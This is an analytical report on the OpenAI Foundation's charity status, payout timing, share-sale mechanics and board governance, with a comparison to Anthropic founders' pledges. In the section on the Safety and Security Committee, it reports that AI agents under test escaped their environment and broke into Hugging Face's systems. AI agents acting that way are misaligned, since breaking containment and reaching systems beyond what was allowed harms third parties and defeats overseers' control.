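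OpenAI's nonprofit easily passed the public support test. From 2020 to 2024 it reported $7.69 million in gifts and $1.18 million in investment income, so its public support was 86.75%. The test doesn't count wealth, and the form excludes gains from selling assets, so the Foundation could sell $25 billion of shares without adding to its total support. The $167 billion it held at the end of 2025 doesn't affect the test as long as the shares pay no dividend.

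The country's largest charity owes its tax status to gifts worth about one twenty-thousandth of its assets. That result is fragile, because nearly all the gifts arrived in 2020 and 2023. OpenAI deducted nothing from its public support for large donors, which suggests that the biggest gifts came through other public charities, perhaps sponsors of donor-advised funds. If a single ordinary donor had given the $5.02 million that arrived in 2023, the 2% cap would have cut public support to 32.1%, just below a third.

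The Foundation could also fail the test by keeping too much cash. If it held $1 billion in the bank throughout 2026 at 4% interest and received no new gifts, the $40 million of interest would reduce public support to about 11%. A charity becomes a private foundation only after failing two years in a row, so the Foundation would have time to react, for example by selling shares only when grants are due.

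A charity that misses the one-third mark has several alternatives:

- It can pass with as little as 10% public support if it shows from its circumstances that it is run as a public organisation, for instance by seeking donations widely and having a representative board. This is the Foundation's likeliest fallback.
- It can use a different one-third test that also counts fees for charitable services. That test allows no more than a third of support to come from investments and unrelated business, so interest on a large cash balance would be a problem here too.
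- It can become a supporting organisation, which exists only to help other public charities. The Foundation would have to tie itself to those charities.
- It can qualify by what it does, as churches, schools and hospitals do. One such category covers organisations that exclusively test for public safety, which a grantmaker can't claim to do.

The 2024 return covers the year before the recapitalization, after which some commentators speculated that the Foundation had become a private foundation. Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, argues that it still qualifies as a public charity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) also describes it as a public charity, with no duty to pay out 5%. The arithmetic supports their view for now. News reports on the 2025 return focus on assets and grants. Anyone who obtains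 the return can check the Foundation's status from the form used, since a private foundation would have had to file Form 990-PF instead of Form 990.

Critics who want a 5% payout should be careful about asking the IRS to reclassify the Foundation. The 20% limit on voting shares would then probably force it to give up control of OpenAI Group, because of its stake and its power over the board. Reclassification also might not produce the full payout. The Foundation could argue that it holds the shares to carry out its mission and not as an investment, which would take them out of the 5% calculation. That argument would be hard to reconcile with Taylor's statement that the stake will fund its philanthropy, but the dispute could last years. A voluntary promise to spend 5% a year would avoid both problems.

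### How long $25 billion takes at different rates

Five percent of $167 billion is about $8.4 billion a year, which would add up to $25 billion in three years. Without the $26.8 billion of rights to shares that EconoTimes includes in its figures, 5% is $7.0 billion a year, and reaching $25 billion would take just over three and a half years.

Money is worth less the later it is paid, because the recipient has less time to invest it. At a 5% discount rate, $1.05 billion paid in a year is worth $1 billion today. The table applies that rate to several schedules for spending $25 billion, with each payment made at the end of the year.

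| Pace | Time to reach $25 billion | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of $167 billion each year | 3 years | $22.7 billion |
| $1 billion in the first year, doubling every year | 5 years | $20.6 billion |
| $2.5 billion a year | 10 years | $19.3 billion |
| $1 billion in the first year, rising 20% a year | 10 years | $18.1 billion |
| $1 billion a year | 25 years | $14.1 billion |

At the slowest pace, the commitment is worth about 56 cents on the dollar, but that estimate depends heavily on the discount rate over such a long period. Someone who thinks 10% is a fairer return on money tied up in an AI company would value the 25-year version at only $9.1 billion.

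The Foundation's record so far looks far worse than any of these. In 2025 it gave $41 million in grants, about 0.025% of its year-end assets. The comparison is partly unfair because the Foundation had held its new stake for only 65 days. The payout rule counts an asset only for the part of the year that a foundation owns it, so a private foundation with the same stake would have owed about $1.5 billion for 2025, not $8.4 billion, and would have had until the end of 2026 to spend it.

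The Foundation was behind even on that gentler test, since it had paid out only several hundred million dollars by early December 2026, according to 凤凰网. The amount required for the next year would be much larger. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two AI policy groups, valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September. A private foundation would have to spend 5% of that, about $10 billion, by the end of 2027.

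### The case for spending soon

Much of the argument for spending the money quickly comes from OpenAI's own leaders. When Taylor announced the recapitalization, he wrote that it gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (artificial general intelligence). In May 2026, when the Foundation put an initial $250 million into its work on AI and jobs, Zaremba and his colleague Divya Siddarth wrote that "the window to get this right is shorter than we're used to", according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026). Not For Private Gain notes that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and argues that $1 billion a year is surprisingly slow for an organisation whose leaders believe that.

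Timing matters most for AI resilience. A programme that helps hospitals defend against AI-assisted hacking does little good if it starts after the attacks. If $12 billion of resilience money arrived in the 2040s, most of the problems it was meant for would already have been solved or have done their damage.

The Foundation also takes a risk by holding nearly all its wealth in one company. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, planned to press the Foundation to diversify in case the AI bubble bursts, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. EconoTimes reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and that the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's projections. The shares won't necessarily fall, but no one can count on them to rise every year.

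Some funders think the OpenAI Foundation is giving too little. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the OpenAI Foundation's first community grants were "an embarrassingly small amount of money". He said this in January 2026, before the larger grants. OpenAI also declined to tell the magazine when it would pay out the $25 billion.

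### The case for waiting

The shares have risen quickly in value so far. If the Foundation had sold $25 billion of them at the October 2025 valuation, that stock would have been worth about $38 billion by September 2026, assuming the two valuations are comparable.

Because the $25 billion is a fixed sum, growth in the value of the Foundation's OpenAI stake only lets it keep its promise with fewer shares. If the stake is worth $130 billion, the commitment takes about 19% of it, and at $200 billion it takes 12.5%. The shares saved would help the public only if the Foundation eventually gave them away too, and it has set no date for that. Fortune (2026) points out that the Foundation doesn't need to keep those shares to control OpenAI.

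Even if the saved shares eventually go to charity, waiting is worthwhile only if they grow faster than the opportunities to use the money disappear. If there is a 5% chance each year that it becomes too late for a grant to help, the shares need to grow by about 5.3% a year to make up for it. If the chance is 20%, they need to grow by 25% a year. The more seriously anyone takes the OpenAI leaders' own predictions about AGI, the harder it is to justify a delay.

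Limited capacity is a better reason to wait. The Foundation hired its first full-time staff only in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported that the Foundation was looking for an executive director and planned to keep hiring all year. Not For Private Gain noted in September that the Foundation still had no chief executive. A staff that small would struggle to give away $8 billion a year well, and shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash quickly. The Foundation is partly responsible for its limited capacity, though, because it could have started hiring sooner.

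Recipients also need time to grow. Superalignment researchers, who got $4.9 million from the nonprofit in 2024, couldn't sensibly have spent a thousand times as much the next year, because they would first have had to train people and set up laboratories. Medical research is a far bigger field, with many institutions that already spend large sums. The Foundation could therefore spend quickly on health, but it has the most trouble doing so on resilience, where delay does the most harm.

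It can ease that problem by approving long grants now and paying them in stages. A university that knows it will get $20 million a year until 2031 can hire permanent staff this year. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, is known for large and predictable yearly grants, so owning a company doesn't prevent a steady payout.

### What a fair deadline would be

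Someone who accepts OpenAI's view of AGI should want the resilience money spent within about three years, the pace of the 5% rule. Someone who gives more weight to limited capacity could reasonably accept $1 billion in the first year, doubling each year after that, which would complete the commitment in early 2031 if the first year began in March 2026. For health, ten years seems defensible. Twenty-five years would be too long, because a new funder needs only a few years to build a staff.

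If the Foundation wants more time because it expects its shares to grow, the public should get some of that growth. At 5% interest from October 2025, a promise of $25 billion would grow to $40.7 billion by October 2035. A deadline with interest would let the Foundation wait when it had a good reason, but the Foundation would no longer save money by delaying.

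## How shares in an AI company become grant money

The OpenAI Foundation has to turn part of its stake into cash to meet any of these timetables. At the end of 2024, the nonprofit had about $14 million in the bank. A year later, EconoTimes reported, it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The shares don't trade on a stock exchange, and the rights are unlikely to produce anything before 2040.

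### The right to further shares

The $26.8 billion is presumably the value of the Foundation's warrant, which requires the share price to rise more than tenfold. OpenAI describes the warrant as a right to buy shares at a set price. Taylor mentioned only a "valuation milestone", which could mean that the Foundation gets its shares as soon as the company reaches a certain value, but OpenAI's fuller description ties the number of shares to the share price when the warrant expires in October 2040.

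Suppose the warrant covers 100 shares that were worth $1 each at the recapitalization, and the set price is $10. If the shares are worth $9 in 2040, the warrant is worthless. If they are worth $20, the Foundation can pay $1,000 for shares worth $2,000. Holders of such warrants can often skip the payment and take the profit in shares, which would be 50 shares at a price of $20 or 75 at $40.

Accountants often value rights like this with the Black–Scholes formula:

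V = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

V is the value of the right to buy one share at a set price K, S is the share price today and T is the number of years left to use that right. r is the interest rate on safe loans, and σ is volatility, a measure of how much the share price swings in a year. N(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x.

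With a share price of $1, a set purchase price of $10, 15 years to run and 4% interest, the right to buy one share is worth about 51 cents at 60% volatility and 21 cents at 40%. Higher volatility makes the warrant more valuable because it raises the chance of a very high share price, while the warrant's value can't fall below zero. Nobody knows how volatile OpenAI's shares will be over the years to 2040, so a reasonable accountant could have valued the warrant at less than half of the $26.8 billion. OpenAI's description also omits the number of shares covered, which outsiders would need to check the valuation.

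Anyone asking what the Foundation can spend this decade should leave the warrant out.

### What a private valuation measures

A private company's valuation is the price per share in its latest share sale, multiplied by its total number of shares. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that investors paid the $11 billion by 6 November. They bought less than 1% of the company, but the price they paid determines the paper value of the rest.

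Headline valuations often overstate what older shares are worth, because new investors commonly get special rights, such as being repaid first if the company fails. This seems to be less of a problem at OpenAI, which said all its shareholders owned the same type of stock after the recapitalization. Resale prices also gave some support to the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*, by The Paypers, reported a valuation of around $880 billion in April on Forge Global, a marketplace for private shares.

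When a company issues new shares, it dilutes its existing shareholders, meaning each owns a smaller part of the company. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, and the $852 billion valuation includes that money, so the existing shareholders' part was worth $730 billion, or 86% of the new total. If the Foundation bought nothing in the round, its stake fell from 26% to about 22%, and shares issued to employees may have reduced it a little more.

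The Foundation doesn't lose money if new investors pay a fair price, because it then owns a smaller share of a more valuable company. A 22% stake was worth about $190 billion in March, up from $130 billion at the recapitalization. But dilution makes the warrant harder to earn than it appears from headline valuations. OpenAI's valuation has grown 2.5 times since October 2025, while its share price, on these figures, has grown only about 2.1 times.

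Giving shares away is different, because the company gets no cash in return. Not For Private Gain raised this problem over OpenAI's proposal that AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. If OpenAI issued new shares, every shareholder's stake would shrink by a twentieth, which would cost the Foundation about $14 billion at the latest valuation. If the Foundation gave up its own shares instead, it would lose about $62 billion and the other shareholders would lose nothing. OpenAI has not said which it intends.

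### What it takes to raise $25 billion

The table assumes that the Foundation owns 22.3% of OpenAI Group and sells at the full valuation.

| Valuation of OpenAI Group | Value of the Foundation's stake | Part of the company it must sell | Part of its own stake it must sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| $426 billion (half the March 2026 figure) | $95 billion | 5.9% | 26% |
| $852 billion (March 2026) | $190 billion | 2.9% | 13% |
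| $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | About $275 billion | 2.0% | 9% |

Even at half the March price, the Foundation could raise the whole $25 billion and keep almost three-quarters of its shares, but finding buyers would be harder. This autumn OpenAI sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. UNN's *AI giant OpenAI valued at $1.25 trillion* (2026) attributes the cut to a collapse in the public market for AI companies. If the Foundation had tried to sell $25 billion of shares in the same weeks, it would have competed with OpenAI for the same investors.

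Large blocks of private shares also tend to sell at a discount. If buyers demanded 15% off, the Foundation would have to sell shares nominally worth $29.4 billion to raise $25 billion. It could get a better price by selling over several years, but that is a poor reason to delay the first sales.

### Tender offers, IPOs and lock-ups

Shareholders in a private company usually can't sell freely, because the company can restrict transfers. A common way to sell is through a tender offer, in which the company arranges for buyers to purchase shares from existing holders at one price, up to a limit. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender*, more than 600 current and former OpenAI workers sold $6.6 billion in shares in October 2025, and about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each. To raise $25 billion, the Foundation would need to be the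 only seller in almost four sales of that size.

An IPO would open a much larger market. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 but warned that it "may be a while", according to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026). It has since delayed its plans. Altman wanted to "get our feet under us" first, according to *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026).

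The Foundation couldn't sell all its shares on the first day after an IPO either. Existing shareholders normally sign a lock-up, an agreement with the banks running the offering not to sell for a set period, often 180 days. The lock-up keeps heavy early selling from pushing down the price. Charities that receive locked-up shares as gifts usually have to accept the same restriction.

US securities law also limits how quickly shareholders who control a company, as the Foundation does, can sell their shares. In any three months, Rule 144 lets them sell up to 1% of a class of shares or its average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater. One percent of OpenAI would be about $12.5 billion at the latest valuation, so the Foundation could raise its $25 billion in roughly six months under this rule alone. It could sell faster by registering the shares with the regulator, as a company does in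 an IPO.

### Where the cash for the 2026 grants came from

According to 钛媒体, the Foundation had paid out several hundred million dollars by early December 2026. News reports don't explain where it got the money. It could have sold shares, received money from OpenAI Group or borrowed.

A share sale is the most likely explanation. The Foundation could have raised $500 million by selling 0.06% of the company at the March valuation, and that sum would have been trivial in a $122 billion round. Taylor had already said that the stake would fund the Foundation's philanthropy. A public charity generally pays no tax on the profit from selling shares.

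A cash gift from OpenAI Group would have been awkward. The company's agreement with the California Attorney General requires it to give the Foundation free support, including staff, research and technology, but doesn't mention money. The Foundation could also lose its tax status as a public charity if the gift were large. A public charity usually needs at least a third of its support to come from the public, and $500 million from the company in 2026 would push the Foundation's share below 5%.

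Borrowing against the shares would avoid both a sale and the tax problem, and the Foundation would still benefit if their price rose. But it would owe interest while its shares pay no dividend, and a lender could seize shares if the price fell far enough. A small loan to cover a few months of grants would be sensible, but borrowing $25 billion would be too risky for a charity.

The Foundation's tax return for 2026 should settle the question, since Form 990 has separate lines for gifts received, sales of assets and loans.

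### Whether selling shares weakens the Foundation's control

The Foundation's power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors comes from its Class N shares, and the California memorandum sets no minimum number the Foundation must hold. OpenAI describes the Foundation's 26% stake separately, as conventional equity, so selling part of that stake doesn't reduce the Foundation's power to appoint directors.

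Further funding rounds shouldn't weaken this control. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, any other shares that carry a vote on directors. It also needs approval to merge or to sell important assets.

The exceptions concern Class B shares, and it is unclear whether their holders can also vote directors out. The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but doesn't use that word for the power to remove them. If Class B shareholders can remove directors, the Foundation's ordinary shares might help it block such a vote, and selling them would weaken its position slightly. Even then, the Foundation could reappoint the removed directors.

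An IPO is a bigger risk to control than a share sale, because companies often rewrite their share classes before listing. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers will survive an IPO. Bonta would get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agreed to weaken those powers, but he gets none before an ordinary share sale.

Selling would also change how much the Foundation gains when OpenAI makes money, but that affects its incentives and not its legal powers.

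### Why founders may wait until after an IPO

American tax law gives Anthropic's founders a good reason to donate shares directly instead of selling them and donating the cash. A founder who paid almost nothing for her shares would owe tax on nearly the whole sale price, at a combined federal and California rate of up to about 37%. If she gives the shares to a charity, neither she nor the charity normally pays that tax. On $100 million of shares, the tax could be up to about $37 million, although a deduction for donating the cash would recover some of it.

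She can also deduct the gift from her taxable income. If she has owned the shares for more than a year, the deduction depends on who receives them and whether they trade on an exchange.

| Recipient | Unlisted shares | Listed shares | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, including a donor-advised fund's sponsor | Full market value | Full market value | 30% of income |
| Most private foundations | Usually only what the donor paid | Full market value | 20% of income |

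A founder who gives $100 million of unlisted shares to her own foundation might be able to deduct only a few hundred dollars. Once the shares count as listed, she can deduct the full $100 million if she has enough income, and carry any unused part forward for five years. She also avoids the formal appraisal that the tax authorities require for large gifts of unlisted shares.

Even after the stock exchange listing, shares under a lock-up might not qualify for the better tax treatment, because their owner can't yet sell them at the market price. A cautious tax adviser would tell an Anthropic founder with a private foundation to wait until the restrictions on her shares end, which for most of the founders' shares could be as late as November 2027. If the founders make no large gifts before then, that is weak evidence that they don't intend to give. After that date, the restrictions would no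 longer explain a lack of large gifts.

Donors can deduct the full value of unlisted shares they give to a donor-advised fund, so the lack of a public listing was never a strong reason not to give. Anthropic's employees gave theirs this way before the company's IPO. Particle.news reports that many OpenAI workers also moved shares into such funds, but gives no total.

Tax deductions matter less to the founders than to an ordinary donor, because a founder who gives away 80% of her shares can't use most of the deductions. Even if an average founder sold her remaining $4.3 billion of shares in a single year, a limit of 30% of income would let her deduct only about $1.3 billion, less than a tenth of her gift.

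### FTX's shares in Anthropic

In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its affiliates invested about $500 million in Anthropic. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away most of his fortune and was already funding work on AI safety, so the Anthropic shares might have paid for much more of that work. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the grants from its charitable arm, the Future Fund, collapsed with it.

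FTX's bankruptcy managers sold about 44.5 million Anthropic shares in 2024 to raise money for FTX's customers and other creditors. They sold the shares in two batches at around $30 a share, raising about $1.3 billion. Adjusted for the ten-for-one split of September 2026, and assuming there was no other split, those shares would have been worth about $39 billion on 23 November, about thirty times the sale price. They made up nearly 8% of Anthropic in early 2024 but would be about 2.6% now because of dilution.

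The managers were right to sell. They owed money to customers who had lost their savings, and it would have been wrong to keep that money invested in an AI company. The customers had a claim on the shares, and Bankman-Fried's charitable plans gave no charity a competing one.

If an Anthropic founder borrowed heavily against shares pledged to charity and the share price crashed, the lender could take the shares, and the charities would get whatever was left. Shares that employees have already moved into donor-advised funds are generally safe from this.

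## Who decides whether and how the money is spent

The OpenAI Foundation's board decides when to sell shares in OpenAI Group, how much of the money to give away and who gets it. Most of its members also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they help run the company whose shares they would be selling. No board oversees the pledge by Anthropic's founders, and each founder decides alone.

### The Foundation's board

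The OpenAI Foundation has eleven directors, assuming no unannounced departures. OpenAI listed eight in mid-2026. The Foundation announced David Vélez and Robin Vince in July, and Paul Christiano followed in September. Most of the backgrounds below come from Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

| Foundation director | Background | Role on OpenAI Group's board |
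|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Runs the AI start-up Sierra | Chair |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, a question-and-answer website | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Cancer doctor who ran the Gates Foundation from 2014 to 2020 | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general who led the National Security Agency | Director |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founded the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners | Director |
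| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Director |
| David Vélez | Founded and runs Nubank, a Latin American digital bank | Director |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an American financial company | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University | Non-voting observer |
| Paul Christiano | Founded the Alignment Research Center and advises the US government on AI testing | Non-voting observer |

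OpenAI describes everyone on its mid-2026 list of directors except Altman as independent. Its agreement with the California Attorney General defines an independent director of OpenAI Group as someone who isn't part of management and who, in that board's opinion, has no relationship that could compromise their judgement. Not For Private Gain points out that Vélez and Vince each run a company that is a significant enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website.

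Both attorneys general wanted a second director to join Kolter in serving only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. The Delaware Department of Justice required two such directors, and Christiano's appointment satisfies that. California's text is stricter because it specifies that a "current" director make the change, which most naturally means someone already on the board in October 2025. Bonta would gain little by insisting on that reading. Christiano isn't a complete outsider, since he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021.

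### How directors get and lose their seats

The Foundation's directors appear to choose one another. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article from November 2023, the bylaws at the time let a majority of directors add or remove board members. If that rule still applies, any six of the eleven could remove Kolter or Christiano.

The board used this power against Altman that month, but he returned within days. Of the directors who removed him, only D'Angelo is still on the board. This gives current directors good reason to be cautious about confronting management.

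Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but shareholders can also remove them. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), this takes a two-thirds vote of the shareholders. Without the Foundation's support, they can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, which would be three of the nine directors.

The Foundation holds about 22% of the shares, too few to block a vote to remove a director on its own. If all shares count equally, removing a director against its wishes would take the votes of about 86% of the remaining shares, which would be hard to organise. The Foundation could also choose the replacement. Other shareholders therefore can't take over the board, but they could remove an individual director who kept putting the mission ahead of profit.

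### The board's power over the company

The board's Safety and Security Committee handles part of the job of controlling OpenAI Group, which is separate from giving money away. Kolter chairs the committee, whose members include D'Angelo, Nakasone and Christiano. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and can hold back a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

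In the Musk trial, Kolter testified that the committee had formally asked for delays twice and caused others by requesting more information. He said the company had not pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that the Foundation uses its power over OpenAI, although he didn't give enough detail to judge how much the delays mattered.

The committee's role in a more serious case is unknown. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About two weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems. It also found no sign that the committee, made up of part-time directors, has its own staff.

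Taylor seemed to see the Foundation mainly as a funder. Asked at the trial whether it had staff working on AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is odd because the Foundation's committee can stop a product launch. The Foundation described itself more accurately in September, when it announced Christiano's appointment and mentioned both its charitable work and its control of the company.

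The committee's approval right over safety and security decisions gives Kolter and his colleagues no special say over grants.

### How a grant gets approved

Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, would handle a request from, for example, a university laboratory seeking $20 million to test AI models for dangerous behaviour. He co-founded OpenAI and worked there for more than a decade. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* that he left the company's frontier research in March 2026 to take the job.

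A laboratory working on Alzheimer's disease would deal with Jacob Trefethen, the head of life sciences. He came from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, where he oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants, and he has no known past job at OpenAI. Anna Makanju, who runs the programme for charities and other civil society groups, was OpenAI's vice president of global impact. According to Inside Philanthropy, her work is more about getting AI tools and training to nonprofits than about grants.

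An executive director is supposed to review the $20 million request next. According to the Associated Press report on WTOP, the new director would oversee grantmaking. Taylor announced the search in March 2026, but the post was still unfilled in September, and no appointment seems to have followed by early December. So the Foundation apparently approved about $1 billion in grants without an executive director to oversee them.

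The programme heads must therefore take their proposals to the board, one of its committees or another staff member, and the Foundation doesn't appear to have said which. The board legally has the final say, but it can delegate. Eleven part-time directors could not have studied each of the 163 community grants in October, so they presumably approved them as a batch, or set the budget and left the choices to staff. They might well vote separately on a $20 million grant. California's agreement mentions a Mission & Strategy Committee of the Foundation's board but doesn't describe the committee's work, which might include handling grants.

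The Foundation has to pay a grant once somebody approves it. Robert Kaiden, the chief financial officer, previously held senior posts at Deloitte and Twitter. Jeff Arnold, an early OpenAI employee, runs operations.

The laboratory has no obvious way to apply. The community fund takes open applications, but in June the OpenAI Foundation's home page had no instructions for health or resilience applicants, only a form to sign up for news.

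### Which rules are public

The Foundation may have sensible internal rules for all this, but it seems to have published very few of them.

| Subject | What is public | What appears to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Grant approval | An executive director will oversee grantmaking | Who can approve how much, and when the board must vote |
| Conflicts of interest | OpenAI promised California that it would have "robust" policies | The policies, including when a director must stay out of a vote |
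| Shareholdings | Altman reportedly owns no shares in OpenAI | What the other directors and the programme heads own |
| Outside advice | A temporary commission gave nonbinding advice in 2025 | A permanent advisory panel, or rules for using outside reviewers |
| Disclosure | Names of the community grantees, and a yearly tax return | A deadline for announcing other grants, or a duty to explain them |

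Directors' shareholdings can affect whether the Foundation spends at all. If a director owned $50 million of OpenAI shares and a large sale by the Foundation would push the price down by 5%, voting for the sale would cost her $2.5 million. Zaremba, Makanju, Arnold and Christiano all used to work for the company, and current and former employees own a large part of it, so any of the four might own shares or might have sold them all. Altman's investments raise a different problem. According to Inside Philanthropy, his fortune is in some 400 other companies, any of which might want a contract or a grant from the Foundation.

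Federal tax law sets a minimum standard for public charities. If the Foundation paid $3 million for software worth $2 million from a company that one of its directors owned, the director would have to ensure the extra $1 million was returned and pay a $250,000 tax. But because this rule targets overpayment, it would probably not stop a reasonable grant to a group that teaches workers to use ChatGPT, the kind of bias that Not For Private Gain raised concerns about in 2025.

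### Whether a shared board can speak for the charity

OpenAI says it put nearly the same people on the boards of the Foundation and the company to avoid "fragmented governance". The two have the same mission, and when Taylor announced the recapitalization, he expected them to work "in concert". This argument has some merit, because directors who see OpenAI Group's accounts can judge better than outsiders when to sell its shares, and a separate board might use its power to dismiss the company's directors clumsily.

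But Kolter's position shows that the Foundation can have informed directors without giving them a vote at the company. California's agreement gives him the right to attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and to receive all the information the board regularly gets. If this access is enough for him to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, it should be enough for other directors to judge when the Foundation should sell shares.

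The interests of the Foundation and OpenAI Group also differ, most obviously over which of them should pay for something. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses, according to Not For Private Gain. The Foundation owns about 22% of OpenAI Group, so a dollar from OpenAI Group would have cost the Foundation about 22 cents, while a dollar from the Foundation cost it the full dollar. A director acting only for the Foundation should have asked why OpenAI Group wasn't paying. At the time, Kolter was the only Foundation director without a vote at OpenAI Group.

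Share sales create a larger conflict. When OpenAI is raising money, its managers would prefer that the Foundation not offer shares to the same investors, but the Foundation might want to sell while demand is high. Nine directors would owe a duty to both OpenAI and the Foundation.

Some of the protections against such conflicts also depend on the company. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training in their separate duties, but OpenAI Group's compliance chief gives it, with outside lawyers. The Foundation's board makes the final decision on how much free help the company must provide, but most of the people deciding would also be directors of the company. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed the California agreement on the charity's behalf, and it isn't publicly known whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer.

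The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the attorneys general acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and board independence when they let OpenAI's recapitalization go ahead. CalMatters asked the company what safeguards, if any, protect the Foundation's independence and got no reply.

Christiano's arrival helps because two directors, Christiano and Kolter, can now speak for the charity without also owing a duty to the company. The other directors can still outvote them nine to two, and both are experts in AI safety rather than grantmaking. Desmond-Hellmann knows far more about running a large foundation, but she also sits on OpenAI Group's board. An easy improvement would be to let Kolter and Christiano, advised by their own lawyer, decide whenever the charity's interests conflict with the company's. It would help even more if Desmond-Hellmann left OpenAI Group's board and served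 only on the Foundation's.

### Why Anthropic's donors decide alone

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors but has no say over the founders' own shares. Dario Amodei has pledged 80% of his wealth, but he could give it to a university or to malaria research, or keep it, and neither the trustees nor Anthropic's board could overrule him. An employee with a donor-advised fund has nearly as much freedom.

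Dividing the decisions among many donors has one advantage for grant applicants. A research group that one founder turns down can ask the other six, or some of the roughly 2,600 employees in the matching programme, whereas a group that the OpenAI Foundation rejects has nobody else to ask there.

The disadvantage is that outsiders have no common set of rules to examine. A founder could fund her friends' projects and never explain why. A private foundation would have to list its grants on a yearly public return, but if she used a donor-advised fund, the public might never learn which grants were hers.

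Anthropic owns the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, so Anthropic's board will decide what the fund does unless the company has given control to somebody else. The trustees therefore have some indirect influence over the company's 5% pledge, but none over the founders' 80% pledge.

### What to ask for

Anyone can get the tax return listed below, and an attorney general could demand the other items from OpenAI. A grant applicant can ask for the approval rules and the conflict-of-interest policy, and even a refusal would be informative.

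- **The Foundation's Form 990 for 2025.** The form asks whether anyone outside the board can appoint directors, whether the charity has a written conflict-of-interest policy and whether it did business with insiders.
- **The current bylaws**, to check whether a majority of the Foundation's directors can still remove the others.
- **The grant approval rules**, with the amounts that staff, a committee and the full board can each approve.
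- **The conflict policies of both organisations**, and a list of what directors and programme heads own in OpenAI Group, its customers and possible grantees.
- **The board's written consent of 15 September 2024**, which sets out the Safety and Security Committee's powers, and the contract that gives the committee its approval right.
- **The Support and Services Agreement**, to see what staff and other help the company must give the Foundation.
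- **For an Anthropic founder, the signed pledge**, if there is one, and the name of the foundation or fund that will hold the shares.
- **The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund's operating agreement**, which should name the people who can spend its money.

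## Whether a foundation can hold to account the company that funds it

Even if every director of the OpenAI Foundation left OpenAI Group's board and sold any shares they owned in the company, they would still be running a charity with nearly all its wealth in that company's stock. If they delayed a product, or paid for research that showed it to be dangerous, the share price could fall and the charity would have less to give away.

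### What a delay could cost

At the November 2026 valuation, the Foundation's stake was worth about $275 billion. If a delayed release cut OpenAI Group's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose nearly $14 billion on paper, about fourteen times what it approved in grants between April and early December. Even at the stake's original value, which OpenAI put at $130 billion, the loss would have been $6.5 billion.

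The Foundation could afford this without cancelling any planned grants, because it would still have about $261 billion, more than ten times its $25 billion commitment.

Owning shares also gives the Foundation a reason to be careful, because a disaster would lower their price. Suppose a faulty model could cause an accident that halves OpenAI Group's value. A delay that costs 5% of the company's value pays for itself if it makes the accident at least ten percentage points less likely. If it makes the accident only two points less likely, the Foundation can expect to lose about $11 billion by delaying. The delay might still be right, because most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on people who own no shares. A charity that exists to benefit humanity should count that harm, even though the share price mostly doesn't reflect it.

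The Foundation's warrant makes this worse, since it pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold.

California's agreement deals with part of the problem. It requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, so they shouldn't weigh the $14 billion at all. It has no comparable rule for the Foundation's grants, where the conflict could affect whom the Foundation funds and what grantees are willing to say about OpenAI.

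### Whether the board will restrain the company

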